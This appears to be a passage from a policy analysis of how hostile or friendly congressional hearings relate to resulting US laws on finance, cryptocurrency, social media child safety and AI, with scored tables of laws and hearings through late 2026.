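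President Bill Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act on December 21, 2000 (Mitchell, *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*). The act wrote the unregulated status of certain derivatives into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*. This was arguably worse for the public than no law, because without the act the CFTC could have tried again to write rules. As with cigarette labels in 1965, the industry wanted a statute because an agency was threatening something stricter.

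A dataset that matched hearings to laws by bill number would not link the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 to its hearings. The hearings dealt with H.R. 4541 and S. 2697, but Congress enacted the text as H.R. 5660, inside a year-end spending law.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after it emerged that the company had hidden debts and inflated its profits. Several committees summoned its executives early in 2002. Kenneth Lay, Enron's former chairman, came to the Senate Commerce Committee in February, declined to answer questions, and listened while senators took turns rebuking him.

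Other committees did the legislative work. Paul Sarbanes, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, held a series of hearings on remedies, beginning with testimony from former heads of the SEC. The witnesses at the hearings behind the bill were mostly experts and former regulators, unlike the industry witnesses at the hostile hearings.

In April the Republican House passed a fairly mild bill by Michael Oxley. Sarbanes's committee approved a stricter one on June 18. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted to misreporting $3.8 billion in expenses, and on July 15 the Senate passed the stricter bill 97 to 0. President George W. Bush signed a law close to the Senate version on July 30.

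Both chambers were reacting to Enron, but one wrote a light bill and the other a strict one, so the crisis did not determine the bills' contents. The WorldCom scandal probably explains the speed of passage and the unanimous vote.

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) examines four of the law's requirements: independent audit committees, limits on other services that auditors sell to their clients, a ban on company loans to executives, and executives' personal certification of accounts. Romano argues that research available to Congress at the time showed these requirements were ill-conceived, and that the political environment explains why Congress enacted them anyway. On this view, a crisis makes laws stricter without making them better. One could reply that a crisis may be the only time when ordinary investors' interests outweigh an organized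 industry's, so waiting for calm would often mean passing no law.

Congress returned to the question in calmer times, at a June 2025 House hearing titled "Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley", where Cunningham (2025) weighed the cost of compliance against benefits such as better financial reporting. Hearings about the cost of a rule are friendlier to companies than hearings about a fraud, and they tend to come years later, when most voters have forgotten the fraud.

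### The crisis of 2008 and the Dodd-Frank Act

Private derivatives were central to the next crash. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the insurer AIG, which had used these derivatives to sell huge amounts of protection against bond defaults, needed a government rescue. Henry Waxman, who had questioned the tobacco executives in 1994, held hostile hearings on both companies in October as chairman of the House Oversight Committee.

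Greenspan testified to Waxman's committee that month and admitted he had found a flaw in the belief that banks' own interests would protect their shareholders. Eight years earlier, senators had welcomed his support for leaving derivatives unregulated. The change in how members treated the same witness on the same subject is strong evidence that a crash drives the tone of hearings.

The Treasury published its plan for the bill later, in June 2009, and the House passed a version in December. In April 2010 a Senate subcommittee interrogated executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs for a whole day. The Senate passed its bill in May, and President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21. The law created a consumer finance bureau, limited banks' trading for their own profit, and required dealers to put many private derivatives through central clearinghouses, which guarantee payment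 if one side defaults.

Congress had also set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel of outside members, but the commission reported six months after the law passed. Pecora's committee also reported after the main laws had passed. According to the U.S. Senate, this was partly why its report included no concrete recommendations.

Brinkley asked in 2010 why there was no inquiry comparable to Pecora's. The economist Barry Eichengreen took up the matter in the World Economic Forum's *Why no Glass-Steagall II?* (2013), crediting Pecora's inquiry with far-reaching reform. Weak publicity, however, doesn't easily explain why the later law did not split up the banks again. Public anger at Wall Street's leaders in 2010 was probably not much milder than in 1933, and bankers fought the reforms in both periods. But the economy was in much better shape in 2010. The government had rescued the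 large banks before most depositors lost anything, which removed some of the pressure for a more drastic law.

### Bankman-Fried comes to Congress

Cryptocurrency gives a fuller record because, within five years, Congress held friendly hearings, then hostile ones after a crash, then friendly ones again. On December 8, 2021, a month after Bitcoin reached a record price, the House Financial Services Committee heard six witnesses, all chief executives in the crypto business. One was Sam Bankman-Fried, the 29-year-old founder of the exchange FTX.

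The witness list didn't mean that the chair was on the industry's side. The transcript, the House Financial Services Committee's *Digital Assets and the Future of Finance* (2022), shows that Maxine Waters, the Democratic chair, wanted to question the companies directly and planned the hearing with the senior Republican, Patrick McHenry. Waters had also formed a group of Democratic members to meet regulators and advocates, and she put statements from banking associations into the record. Counting only the witnesses would miss these other views.

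In his opening statement, McHenry described a nineteenth-century English law that required someone to walk in front of each car waving a red flag, and warned against "knee-jerk reactions". He asked members, "Do you know enough about this technology to have a serious debate?" The question frames caution about the industry as ignorance, though it also sounds like a plea for information.

Bankman-Fried told members that FTX was transparent and controlled risk around the clock, and he said it was healthy that regulation was coming. Charles Cascarilla of Paxos, another witness, said rules must keep customers' assets separate from a company's own. A jury later found that Bankman-Fried had been taking FTX customers' money. A friendly hearing informs members only if the witnesses are honest, and nobody on this panel had a reason to challenge FTX's account.

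The industry was pleased with the hearing. The Digital Chamber's *House Financial Services Hearing* (2021), from a trade group, reported "curiosity, informed questions, and even some encouragement" where many had expected indignation. The group had spent weeks meeting committee members beforehand. EY's *House Financial Services Committee questions CEOs on cryptocurrency risks and benefits* (2021) described a less friendly session, in which Democrats raised the coins' volatility and their use by criminals. Members also asked about environmental harm and cybersecurity, according to the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group. Overall, the hearing was friendly in both tone and witness mix.

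Bankman-Fried testified to the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC, in February 2022. The hearing record, *Examining Digital Assets* (2022), also includes answers from Perianne Boring, who led the same trade group, and the law professor Kevin Werbach. In May the cryptocurrency Terra collapsed and wiped out some $40 billion. The witnesses at a House Agriculture subcommittee hearing on June 23 still included two more crypto executives, and Bankman-Fried sent a written statement.

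In August the leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee, Democrat Debbie Stabenow and Republican John Boozman, introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. It would have made crypto exchanges register with the CFTC and keep customers' assets separate from their own. Bankman-Fried lobbied for it. Some other crypto companies disliked it because they feared small software projects could not meet rules that a large exchange could. Stigler thought established firms look for this kind of advantage in regulation.

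FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Bankman-Fried's support had become an embarrassment, and the bill never reached a committee vote. Its rules might still have helped, since LedgerX, the part of the FTX group that the CFTC already regulated, kept its customers' money separate and stayed solvent. But the losses fell mostly on customers of FTX's offshore exchange, which an American law might not have covered.

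| Date | Committee | Witnesses | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | House Financial Services | Six crypto executives | No bill from that hearing |
| February 2022 | Senate Agriculture | Included Bankman-Fried, a trade group leader and a professor | The bill of August 2022 |
| December 13, 2022 | House Financial Services | The executive handling FTX's bankruptcy, alone | No law |
| December 14, 2022 | Senate Banking | A law professor and an actor, both critics of crypto; an investor FTX had paid to promote it; a think tank analyst | No law |
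| June 2023 | House Financial Services | Included two crypto executives, a former SEC lawyer and the head of the futures industry's self-regulator | A bill that passed only the House, in May 2024 |
| February 2025 | Senate Banking subcommittee | Two crypto company representatives, a private lawyer and a former CFTC chair | The stablecoin law of July 2025 |
| April 2025 | House Financial Services subcommittee | Two private lawyers, a crypto company's lawyer and a think tank critic | The Clarity Act, which passed the House in July 2025 |

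Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried the evening before the December 13 hearing, so members directed their anger at an absent witness. A few weeks later Republicans took over the House, and McHenry became chairman. According to *The Future of Digital Assets* (2023), a summary by the securities trade group SIFMA, Republicans at the June 2023 hearing argued that slow action would push the industry abroad, while Democrats asked whether rushing might do harm. Only seven months after the collapse, the House committee was again discussing how to give the industry clear rules. The official transcript also includes answers from Aaron Kaplan, whose company had chosen to register with the SEC, so the industry was divided.

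### The GENIUS Act and the Clarity Act

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. President Donald Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, on July 18, 2025. No recent crash prompted it. *The crypto world braces for Elizabeth Warren's return. Has anything changed?* (Roberts, 2026) describes how the industry spent heavily in 2024 to help elect Trump and unseat its critics in Congress.

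Parts of the law closely resemble testimony from December 2021. Denelle Dixon of the Stellar Development Foundation, which supports a payment network, asked the House committee for full reserves behind each coin, regular public disclosure, and a statement that payment stablecoins are not securities. Dixon also objected to a proposal from a group of federal regulators to let only insured banks issue stablecoins. The law requires full reserves and monthly disclosure, says approved coins are not securities, and lets companies other than banks issue them.

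Unlike in the nuclear waste study, the order of events here is consistent with the testimony having influenced the outcome. That doesn't prove Dixon's testimony mattered, because the industry was asking for the same things in private meetings and later hearings. But companies did get most of the terms they had asked for at their friendly hearing, and the regulators lost the limit they had proposed.

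The second law the industry wanted, the Clarity Act, would set rules for trading other cryptocurrencies. It would split oversight between the SEC and the far smaller CFTC, with the CFTC getting most of it. Critics saw this as a way to escape scrutiny, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Executives denied it, and a Coinbase official told reporters that tens of millions of Americans were investing without clear oversight.

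In July 2026, Senate Republicans added ethics rules for public officials, including the president, to their crypto bill, but Democrats remained opposed (Roll Call, *Revised GOP crypto package doesn't assuage Democrats' concerns*, 2026). On September 15, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on moving the bill forward, eleven votes short of the 60 it needed. All Democrats and four Republicans voted no (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). Traditional banks had also worked against the bill, according to Roberts.

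In early December 2026 the bill was still stalled, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless the Senate revives it. The House's friendly hearing has so far led to no law. The delay isn't a clear win for the bill's opponents, because the regulators Trump appointed can stay lenient without the bill.

### Strength and the crisis argument

The laws score as follows on the four-part scale. The rows for 2000 and Dodd-Frank cover only private derivatives, so they can be compared directly.

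| Law | Coverage | Duties | Enforcement | Preemption | Total (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-Steagall, 1933 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10: strong |
| Derivatives law, 2000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1: weak |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11: strong |
| Dodd-Frank derivatives rules, 2010 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8: strong |
| GENIUS Act, 2025 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8: strong |

The GENIUS Act's score is the least certain. The act gets 3 points for duties because issuers need official approval, but only 1 for coverage because it deals with a single product. A stricter reading of how far it displaces state licensing would lower the total to 7, which counts as weak. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who supported the act, called it a "light-touch approach". Companies wanted it despite its score, as Philip Morris had wanted the 2009 tobacco law.

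Sorting the hearings by crash and tone gives a rough test of the crisis argument.

| | Friendly or mild hearings | Hostile hearings |
|---|---|---|
| After a crash or major failure | 1932: no law. 2022, after Terra: a bill but no law | 1933–34, 2002 and 2008–10: strong laws. December 2022, after FTX: no law |
| No recent crash | 2000: a weak law. 2021: no law. 2025: a borderline strong law on stablecoins, and no law yet on trading | None |

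Among the episodes that followed a crash, three of the four with hostile hearings led to strong laws, and neither of the two with mild hearings did. Tone seems to explain the difference, but there were only two mild cases, and the crashes differed in size. The banking crisis of the early 1930s closed thousands of banks and cost ordinary depositors their savings, while Terra's failure hurt people who had bought crypto.

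FTX is the main exception among the hostile episodes, perhaps because of its timing. The hearings took place in the last weeks of a Congress, just before the House changed hands. Pecora's best-known hearings came at the start of a new president's term, when Congress had time and a large majority to act. FTX's failure also did little damage to the rest of the economy, so members who ignored it ran less risk of losing votes.

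A bigger obstacle is that none of these episodes includes a hostile hearing in a calm market, so they can't show how hostility affects legislation without a crash. Waxman's tobacco hearings of 1985 and 1994 come closest, and only the 1985 hearings led to a law.

The crisis argument explains the tone of hearings, as Greenspan's two appearances show, and the timing of strict laws. It explains the contents of those laws less well, because in 1933 and 2002 they depended on bills that a committee had drafted before the final shock. It also can't explain the laws of 2000 and 2025, which Congress passed in good times because companies wanted them. The consent route fits those laws better, and friendly hearings were one of several places where the industry made its wishes known.

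Hackers stole $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance in October 2026, and after the Democrats' gains in November, Elizabeth Warren, a longtime critic of the industry, expects to take over the Senate Banking Committee in January. Her chairmanship would test the crisis argument against the selection effect. Both predict harsher hearings, but only the crisis argument predicts that the theft will lead to stricter bills. Under the selection effect, a chair who already wanted strict rules would have written them anyway. Warren's new bills could be compared with her earlier proposals to judge whether the theft made any difference.

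## Social media hearings and the laws that followed

Unlike the financial cases, social media provides a series of hostile hearings without a crash. Since 2018, members of both parties have attacked social media companies over repeated scandals. Few federal laws have followed, and the best-known hearings contributed little to the two strongest.

### Four famous hearings

| Hearing | Tone | Witnesses | Bills by members involved | Fate |
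|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 10–11, 2018: two Senate committees, then House Energy and Commerce | Critical but often polite | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, alone | Two Senate privacy bills, by Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal and by Amy Klobuchar and John Kennedy | Neither reached a committee vote |
| October 5, 2021: Senate Commerce subcommittee | Warm toward the witness, hostile to Facebook | Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, alone | Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), by Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn | Passed the Senate in 2024, no law |
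| March 23, 2023: House Energy and Commerce | Hostile from both parties | Shou Chew of TikTok, alone | A general privacy bill by the chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers | No committee vote |
| January 31, 2024: Senate Judiciary | Hostile | The heads of Meta (Facebook's parent), TikTok, Snap, X and Discord | Several child safety bills that the committee had approved in 2023 | One minor law |

Only company chiefs testified at three of these hearings, and senators repeatedly thanked Haugen at the fourth. Counting witnesses' affiliations or polite words could therefore make all four look friendly, even though Haugen's hearing was the most damaging for Facebook.

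The 2018 hearings followed the news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. More than forty senators questioned Zuckerberg for up to five minutes each. Democrats mostly asked about privacy, while Ted Cruz and some other Republicans asked whether Facebook suppressed conservative views. Both parties were angry at Facebook, but they didn't unite behind a bill because their complaints called for different laws, one limiting data collection and the other limiting the removal of posts. Facebook's shares rose 4.5 percent on the first day, much as one would expect from Ridge's study of testimony and share prices.

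The main obstacle to a general privacy law was preemption of state law. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a privacy bill by 53 to 2, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it would override her state's stronger protections, and the House never voted on it. McMorris Rodgers tried again in 2024, a year after telling Chew that Congress should ban TikTok. This time House Republican leaders objected, and the committee canceled its markup shortly before it was due to start.

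Haugen had copied thousands of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls, and The Wall Street Journal had begun publishing stories based on them three weeks before the hearing. Blumenthal and Blackburn, who led the subcommittee, introduced KOSA four months after the hearing. Haugen's main advice was to create a specialized regulator and to narrow Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but KOSA relied on the FTC and left Section 230 alone. The testimony seems to have given the sponsors momentum but had less influence on the bill's contents.

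This time, the bills came before the hearing, which was held in January 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved them in the spring of 2023, and its chair, Dick Durbin, wanted floor votes. Three of the five executives came only after the committee subpoenaed them. Parents sat behind the executives holding photographs of dead children, and Senator Josh Hawley pressed Mark Zuckerberg until he turned around and apologized to the parents.

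One of those bills, the REPORT Act, became law that May. It makes platforms report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, in addition to the abuse images they already had to report. The Senate had passed it in December 2023, so the hearing can't explain why it passed there, although it may have helped the bill pass the House.

### Two exceptions

On April 11, 2018, while Zuckerberg was testifying to the House, President Trump signed FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution, and it removed Section 230's protection for sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking.

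FOSTA grew out of hostile hearings about a single company, the classified advertising site Backpage. A Senate subcommittee spent almost two years investigating the site, and in 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce a subpoena against its chief executive. In January 2017 the subcommittee reported that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide evidence of child trafficking. The company's executives refused to answer questions at a hearing the same day. Senator Rob Portman, who had led the inquiry, introduced a bill that August.

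The hearing on Portman's bill was more balanced. The witnesses included the mother of a murdered 16-year-old whom traffickers had advertised on Backpage, California's attorney general, a law professor who opposed the bill, and the Internet Association, which represented Facebook and Google. The association opposed the first draft, while the software company Oracle supported the bill. In November the association switched sides after the sponsors clarified that the bill covered only sites that knowingly assisted trafficking. The House then passed FOSTA 388 to 25, and the Senate passed it 97 to 2.

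The law that forced ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the American business or face a ban had a different origin. Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led a House committee on competition with China, drafted it quietly and introduced it in March 2024. Two days later, the Energy and Commerce Committee heard from national security officials in a closed session and approved the bill 50 to 0. TikTok urged its users to call Congress, and the volume of calls seems to have convinced some members that the app had too much influence. The House passed the bill within a week of the committee vote.

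The TikTok bill might have stalled in the Senate if Speaker Mike Johnson had not attached a revised version to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it on April 24. Chew's hostile public hearing thirteen months earlier had shown that both parties distrusted TikTok, but the committee voted on the bill after testimony that was closed to the public.

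| | FOSTA | TikTok law | KOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Websites that knowingly assist the sex trade | Mainly one company | Most large platforms |
| Sympathetic victims or an enemy | Trafficked children | The Chinese government | Children harmed online, and bereaved parents |
| Split in the industry | Oracle in favor early, the main trade group later | American rivals stood to gain users | Snap, X, Microsoft and Apple in favor, Meta's and Google's trade groups against |
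| Support from party leaders | Both chambers | Both chambers and the president | Senate leaders, but not the Speaker in 2024 |

Victims and a divided industry were not enough to pass KOSA. The bill lacked a narrow target, which may partly explain why it also lacked the support of House leaders. A rule about the design of every large platform affects lawful speech, which worries both civil libertarians and conservatives. FOSTA and the TikTok law were narrower, since one dealt with crime and the other with ownership. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. We can't tell from three bills which advantage matters most, because FOSTA and the TikTok law had nearly all of them.

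| Law or bill | Coverage | Duties | Enforcement | Preemption | Total (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTA, 2018 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11: strong |
| TikTok law, 2024 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9: strong |
| REPORT Act, 2024 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9: weak |
| KOSA, as the Senate passed it in 2024 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10: strong, if enacted |

The REPORT Act is weak despite its total score because it requires only reporting. FOSTA's score overstates its strength because the scale measures how many companies a law covers but not how much of their business it affects.

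A high score doesn't guarantee much enforcement either. The Government Accountability Office found that by March 2021 federal prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal provision only once. They had shut down Backpage under older laws, days before Trump signed FOSTA. Trump postponed enforcement of the TikTok law for a year, until a new company with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American business in January 2026.

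### The Kids Online Safety Act

KOSA's central provision is a duty of care, which would require platforms to design features with reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, anxiety and depression. It would also make the most protective settings the default for children. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in 2022 and again in 2023, and on July 30, 2024, the Senate passed it 91 to 3 in a package with a children's privacy bill. Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Ron Wyden voted no.

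In February 2024, the sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act weakened it to address objections from LGBTQ groups, not the industry. The groups feared that conservative state attorneys general would use the bill's duty of care to suppress material about gay and transgender people. The sponsors left enforcement of that duty to the FTC alone, and several of the groups dropped their opposition.

| Date | Change | Effect | Who wanted it |
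|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | State attorneys general can't enforce the duty of care | Weaker | LGBTQ groups |
| September 2024 | A House committee removes anxiety, depression and eating disorders from the duty | Weaker | House Republicans, citing free speech |
| December 2024 | The Senate sponsors add protections for speech | Slightly weaker | X, which helped write them |
| By March 2026 | The House version replaces the duty of care with "reasonable policies" and overrides more state laws | Weaker | House Republican drafters |
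| June 2026 | The House version allows stricter state laws and adds privacy rules | Stronger | House Democrats |

Johnson did not bring any version of KOSA to the floor in 2024. He said he supported the goal but worried about its effect on free speech. The bill lapsed in January 2025, even though Elon Musk, who owned X, had endorsed the December version. Meta opposed the bill throughout. In December 2024 the company announced a $10 billion data center in Louisiana, Johnson's home state. Some of the bill's supporters saw a connection, but the timing alone doesn't establish one.

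Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced their bill in May 2025, and the Senate's majority and minority leaders both cosponsored it. House Republicans wrote their own bill. In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee combined twelve bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it on a party-line vote. According to Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026), the drafters omitted the duty of care partly because they were concerned it would not survive in court. That concern may well have been sincere, since free speech groups with no sympathy for Meta shared it, but the technology industry also largely opposed the duty and got the outcome it wanted.

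The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, then needed Democratic votes. In June, he and the senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on the changes in the table's last row, which Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes in detail. They also deleted a clause that told companies to consider technical feasibility when writing their policies, which would have given the companies an excuse to do less. The House passed the bill 267 to 117 on June 29, only eleven votes more than the two-thirds majority required under its fast procedure.

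The compromise didn't satisfy the Senate sponsors. Blumenthal called the revised bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026), and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators described the House package as "toothless". On the four-part scale, however, a duty of care and a requirement for reasonable policies would both score 2 for duties. They differ in what a court could later hold a company responsible for. Under a duty of care, a company that knew its feed worsened eating disorders would have to change the design. Under the House bill, it would need policies against a list of harms that includes sexual exploitation, threats of violence and drug sales, but not eating disorders.

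The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA, including its duty of care, on August 5, 2026. Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, reported that the vote was unanimous. Shortly before the October recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Paul objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that members of both chambers regarded the duty of care as a red line.

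A House subcommittee had already dropped a tougher proposal from Representative Erin Houchin to ban children under 16 from social media. In early September, it replaced the ban with a rule that platforms get parents' consent before processing those children's data.

As of early December 2026, the Senate had not voted on KOSA in this Congress, which ends in January. Any new attempt will need a new lead sponsor because Blackburn is leaving to become governor of Tennessee, according to West's *Gov.-Elect Blackburn Outlines First Legislative Priorities for 2027*.

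Much of the bargaining over KOSA has taken place outside hearings, so a dataset of testimony won't capture it. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that the Trump administration was negotiating to pass the bill in exchange for blocking state AI laws. Zuckerberg met privately in the office of Senate Majority Leader John Thune in March 2026, as a photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) records.

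### Do the members who attack companies also legislate?

Before the January 2024 hearing, six prominent members of the Senate Judiciary Committee had each sponsored a bill on its subject. Their record suggests that the senators who were harshest on camera stayed interested afterward, which is evidence against the idea that hostile hearings replace legislation.

- Blackburn's REPORT Act, written with Jon Ossoff, became law.
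- Blumenthal and Blackburn's KOSA passed the Senate.
- Klobuchar's SHIELD Act, on sharing intimate images without consent, passed the Senate in July 2024.
- Lindsey Graham's EARN IT Act, which would narrow Section 230 for child abuse material, won committee approval in 2020, 2022 and 2023 but no floor vote.
- Durbin and Hawley's STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms, won committee approval in 2023 and 2025.

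Tom Cotton was widely ridiculed for repeatedly asking Chew, a Singaporean, whether he had ties to the Chinese Communist Party, but even he had cosponsored a bill to set a minimum age for social media.

Hawley and Durbin were still holding hearings in November 2026, when their subcommittee heard from survivors of child exploitation on the gaming platform Roblox. The day before, they had introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). They had also gotten their STOP CSAM proposal into an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

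Mullin (2026) reported in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, an Electronic Frontier Foundation article, that a vote on the defense bill was likely in the week after December 4. The foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the proposal because it thinks the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from offering encrypted messages. If the proposal survives, it will become law the way the TikTok bill did, as part of a larger bill that Congress felt it had to pass.

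This group is small and not random. Senators who already have a bill get more attention at a hearing, partly because they know the subject. A proper test would score every member's questions at dozens of hearings, then compare how many bills the harsh and mild questioners advanced over the next two years. It would need to adjust for majority status, which affects both how much members grandstand and how many bills they pass.

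The six senators' persistence counts against the idea that individual members attack companies instead of legislating. It is harder to dismiss a broader version, in which committee approval and requests for unanimous consent are also easy ways to take a position when everyone expects the bill to die later. A senator could vote for KOSA in July 2024 and get full credit with parents while knowing that the House might never take it up. But this explanation doesn't fit the sponsors well, since they spent years on the tedious, little-publicized work of rewriting the bill to win over its critics.

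Party division explains more of the failures to legislate than the tone of the hearings does. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about bias in 2018, preemption in 2022, and speech from 2024 on, and each dispute was over a specific clause that a harsher hearing would not have settled.

### Companies, courts and states

Defenders of hostile hearings can reply that federal statutes are the wrong measure. In April 2018, the week Zuckerberg testified, Facebook stopped funding the campaign against a proposed California ballot measure on privacy. The state legislature passed a privacy law in June, partly to keep the measure off the ballot. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, but the agency had confirmed its investigation before the hearings, so they did not prompt it.

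Companies also tend to act just before Congress does. Three weeks before the January 2024 hearing, Meta announced new limits on what teenagers could see, and it introduced restricted accounts for teenagers the day before the House committee voted on KOSA that September. These steps may have helped children, but they also gave wavering members a reason to think a law was less urgent. A hostile hearing could thus improve a company's behavior while making a law less likely.

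The largest result came from the states. Several attorneys general began investigating Instagram in November 2021, six weeks after Haugen testified, and dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories, subject to a federal court's approval. Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) lists the terms:

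- a system for estimating users' ages, which outsiders would test every year
- a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers across Meta's platforms
- no access to most of Facebook and Instagram from midnight to 6 a.m.
- no push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

About $5.3 billion of the money depends on whether TikTok, Snap and YouTube limit teenagers' use and reach settlements of their own. Meta therefore has a reason to want its rivals to face the same rules, as Philip Morris did with tobacco regulation.

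The settlement is more specific than KOSA and in some ways stricter, since it requires age verification and neither the Senate bill nor the House bill would. But it lasts only ten years, binds only Meta and imposes no duty of care. It also bypasses legislators, which troubles some civil libertarians. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the attorneys general were using a settlement to get what they could not get through legislation.

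The states' case is hard to credit to the hearing, because Haugen's documents would have reached the attorneys general through the press anyway. Like the tobacco executives' denials in 1994, the hearing probably drew more attention to evidence that already existed. Its own contribution may have been to keep the story in the news for the six weeks before the states announced their investigation.

A weak federal law could also hurt the people it is meant to protect by undermining their lawsuits. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, argued in June 2026 that the House bill would shield companies in court by establishing that they have no duty to design safe products, according to Roll Call. Pallone disagreed, saying the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling" and left states free to impose a duty of care. If Leary is right, families who are suing a platform would be better off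 with no law than with the KIDS Act. Under Pallone's reading, the bill would not hurt those families and would help children in states without their own rules.

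## AI hearings since 2023: witnesses and tone

Unlike the heads of social media companies, AI executives have had a varied reception in Congress. Some committees have asked them for advice, while others have heard instead from bereaved parents or former employees. OpenAI's chief executive asked for nearly opposite policies at two friendly hearings, so the AI hearings can show whether a hearing's tone indicates what the industry wants.

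### Ten hearings compared

The table covers ten prominent hearings. None was on a specific bill. The codes are original and follow three rules:

- A witness counts as industry if they appeared for a company that builds or supplies AI, for an investor in such companies, or for a trade association that represents them.
- A hearing is friendly or hostile according to the definitions given at the beginning, applied to AI companies whether or not they sent a witness. It is split if members divided by party.
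- If the best evidence of tone is the hearing's title, the table gives the title. Committees announce titles before anyone testifies, so they show what the chair intended.

| Hearing | Majority | Witnesses | Tone toward AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023: Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Democratic | 2 industry (OpenAI, IBM), 1 professor | Friendly. Cory Booker: "one of the best hearings I've had this Congress" |
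| July 25, 2023: same subcommittee | Democratic | 1 industry (Anthropic), 2 professors | Friendly. Senators mostly asked how to regulate |
| September 12, 2023: same subcommittee | Democratic | 2 industry (Microsoft, Nvidia), 1 professor | Friendly. The chair credited witnesses with shaping senators' plans |
| September 17, 2024: same subcommittee | Democratic | 4 former insiders at AI companies | Hostile. Most witnesses were critics |
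| May 8, 2025: Senate Commerce | Republican | 4 industry | Friendly. Tim Sheehy: "Certainly makes me sleep better at night" |
| May 21, 2025: House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | Republican | 2 industry (a trade association, an investor), 1 think tank, 1 advocacy group | Split |
| September 16, 2025: Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Republican | 3 parents, 1 advocacy group, 1 psychologists' association | Hostile. The chair accused companies of putting profit before children |
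| September 18, 2025: House Judiciary subcommittee | Republican | Included 2 from think tanks and 1 from a university, all for preemption | Friendly title, which asked whether the country wanted "Californication" |
| June 11, 2026: Senate Banking | Republican | 1 trade association, 2 think tanks, 1 advocacy group | Friendly title, which promised "American Dominance" |
| September 30, 2026: Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Republican | 2 groups that test AI models, 1 AI forecasting group, 1 law professor, 1 cybersecurity company | Hostile from the chair, who said "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" |

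Twelve of the 35 witnesses (34 percent) came from industry, excluding the House Judiciary hearing, for which the table lists only the Republicans' witnesses. That is twice the 17 percent share of business witnesses that Ban and colleagues found across all hearings over six decades. But these hearings are the ones that drew attention, so the figure is weak evidence about AI hearings in general.

The chair's party explains almost none of the variation in industry's share of witnesses. Industry supplied 5 of the 13 witnesses under Democratic chairs and 7 of the 22 under Republican ones. Republicans differed much more from one another. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, invited four company witnesses and no one else in May 2025. Josh Hawley, also a Republican senator, held two hearings with ten witnesses, none from an AI company. Researchers who used party as a proxy for a chair's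 wishes would miss this difference.

Some of the codes are debatable. Margaret Mitchell testified in September 2024 as a former Google researcher, but she worked for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so she would be an industry witness if classified by employer. Apollo Research, one of the testing groups at the September 2026 hearing, had worked with OpenAI to test OpenAI's models. Reclassifying either one would not change the tone of the hearing, but it could change a percentage in a small sample.

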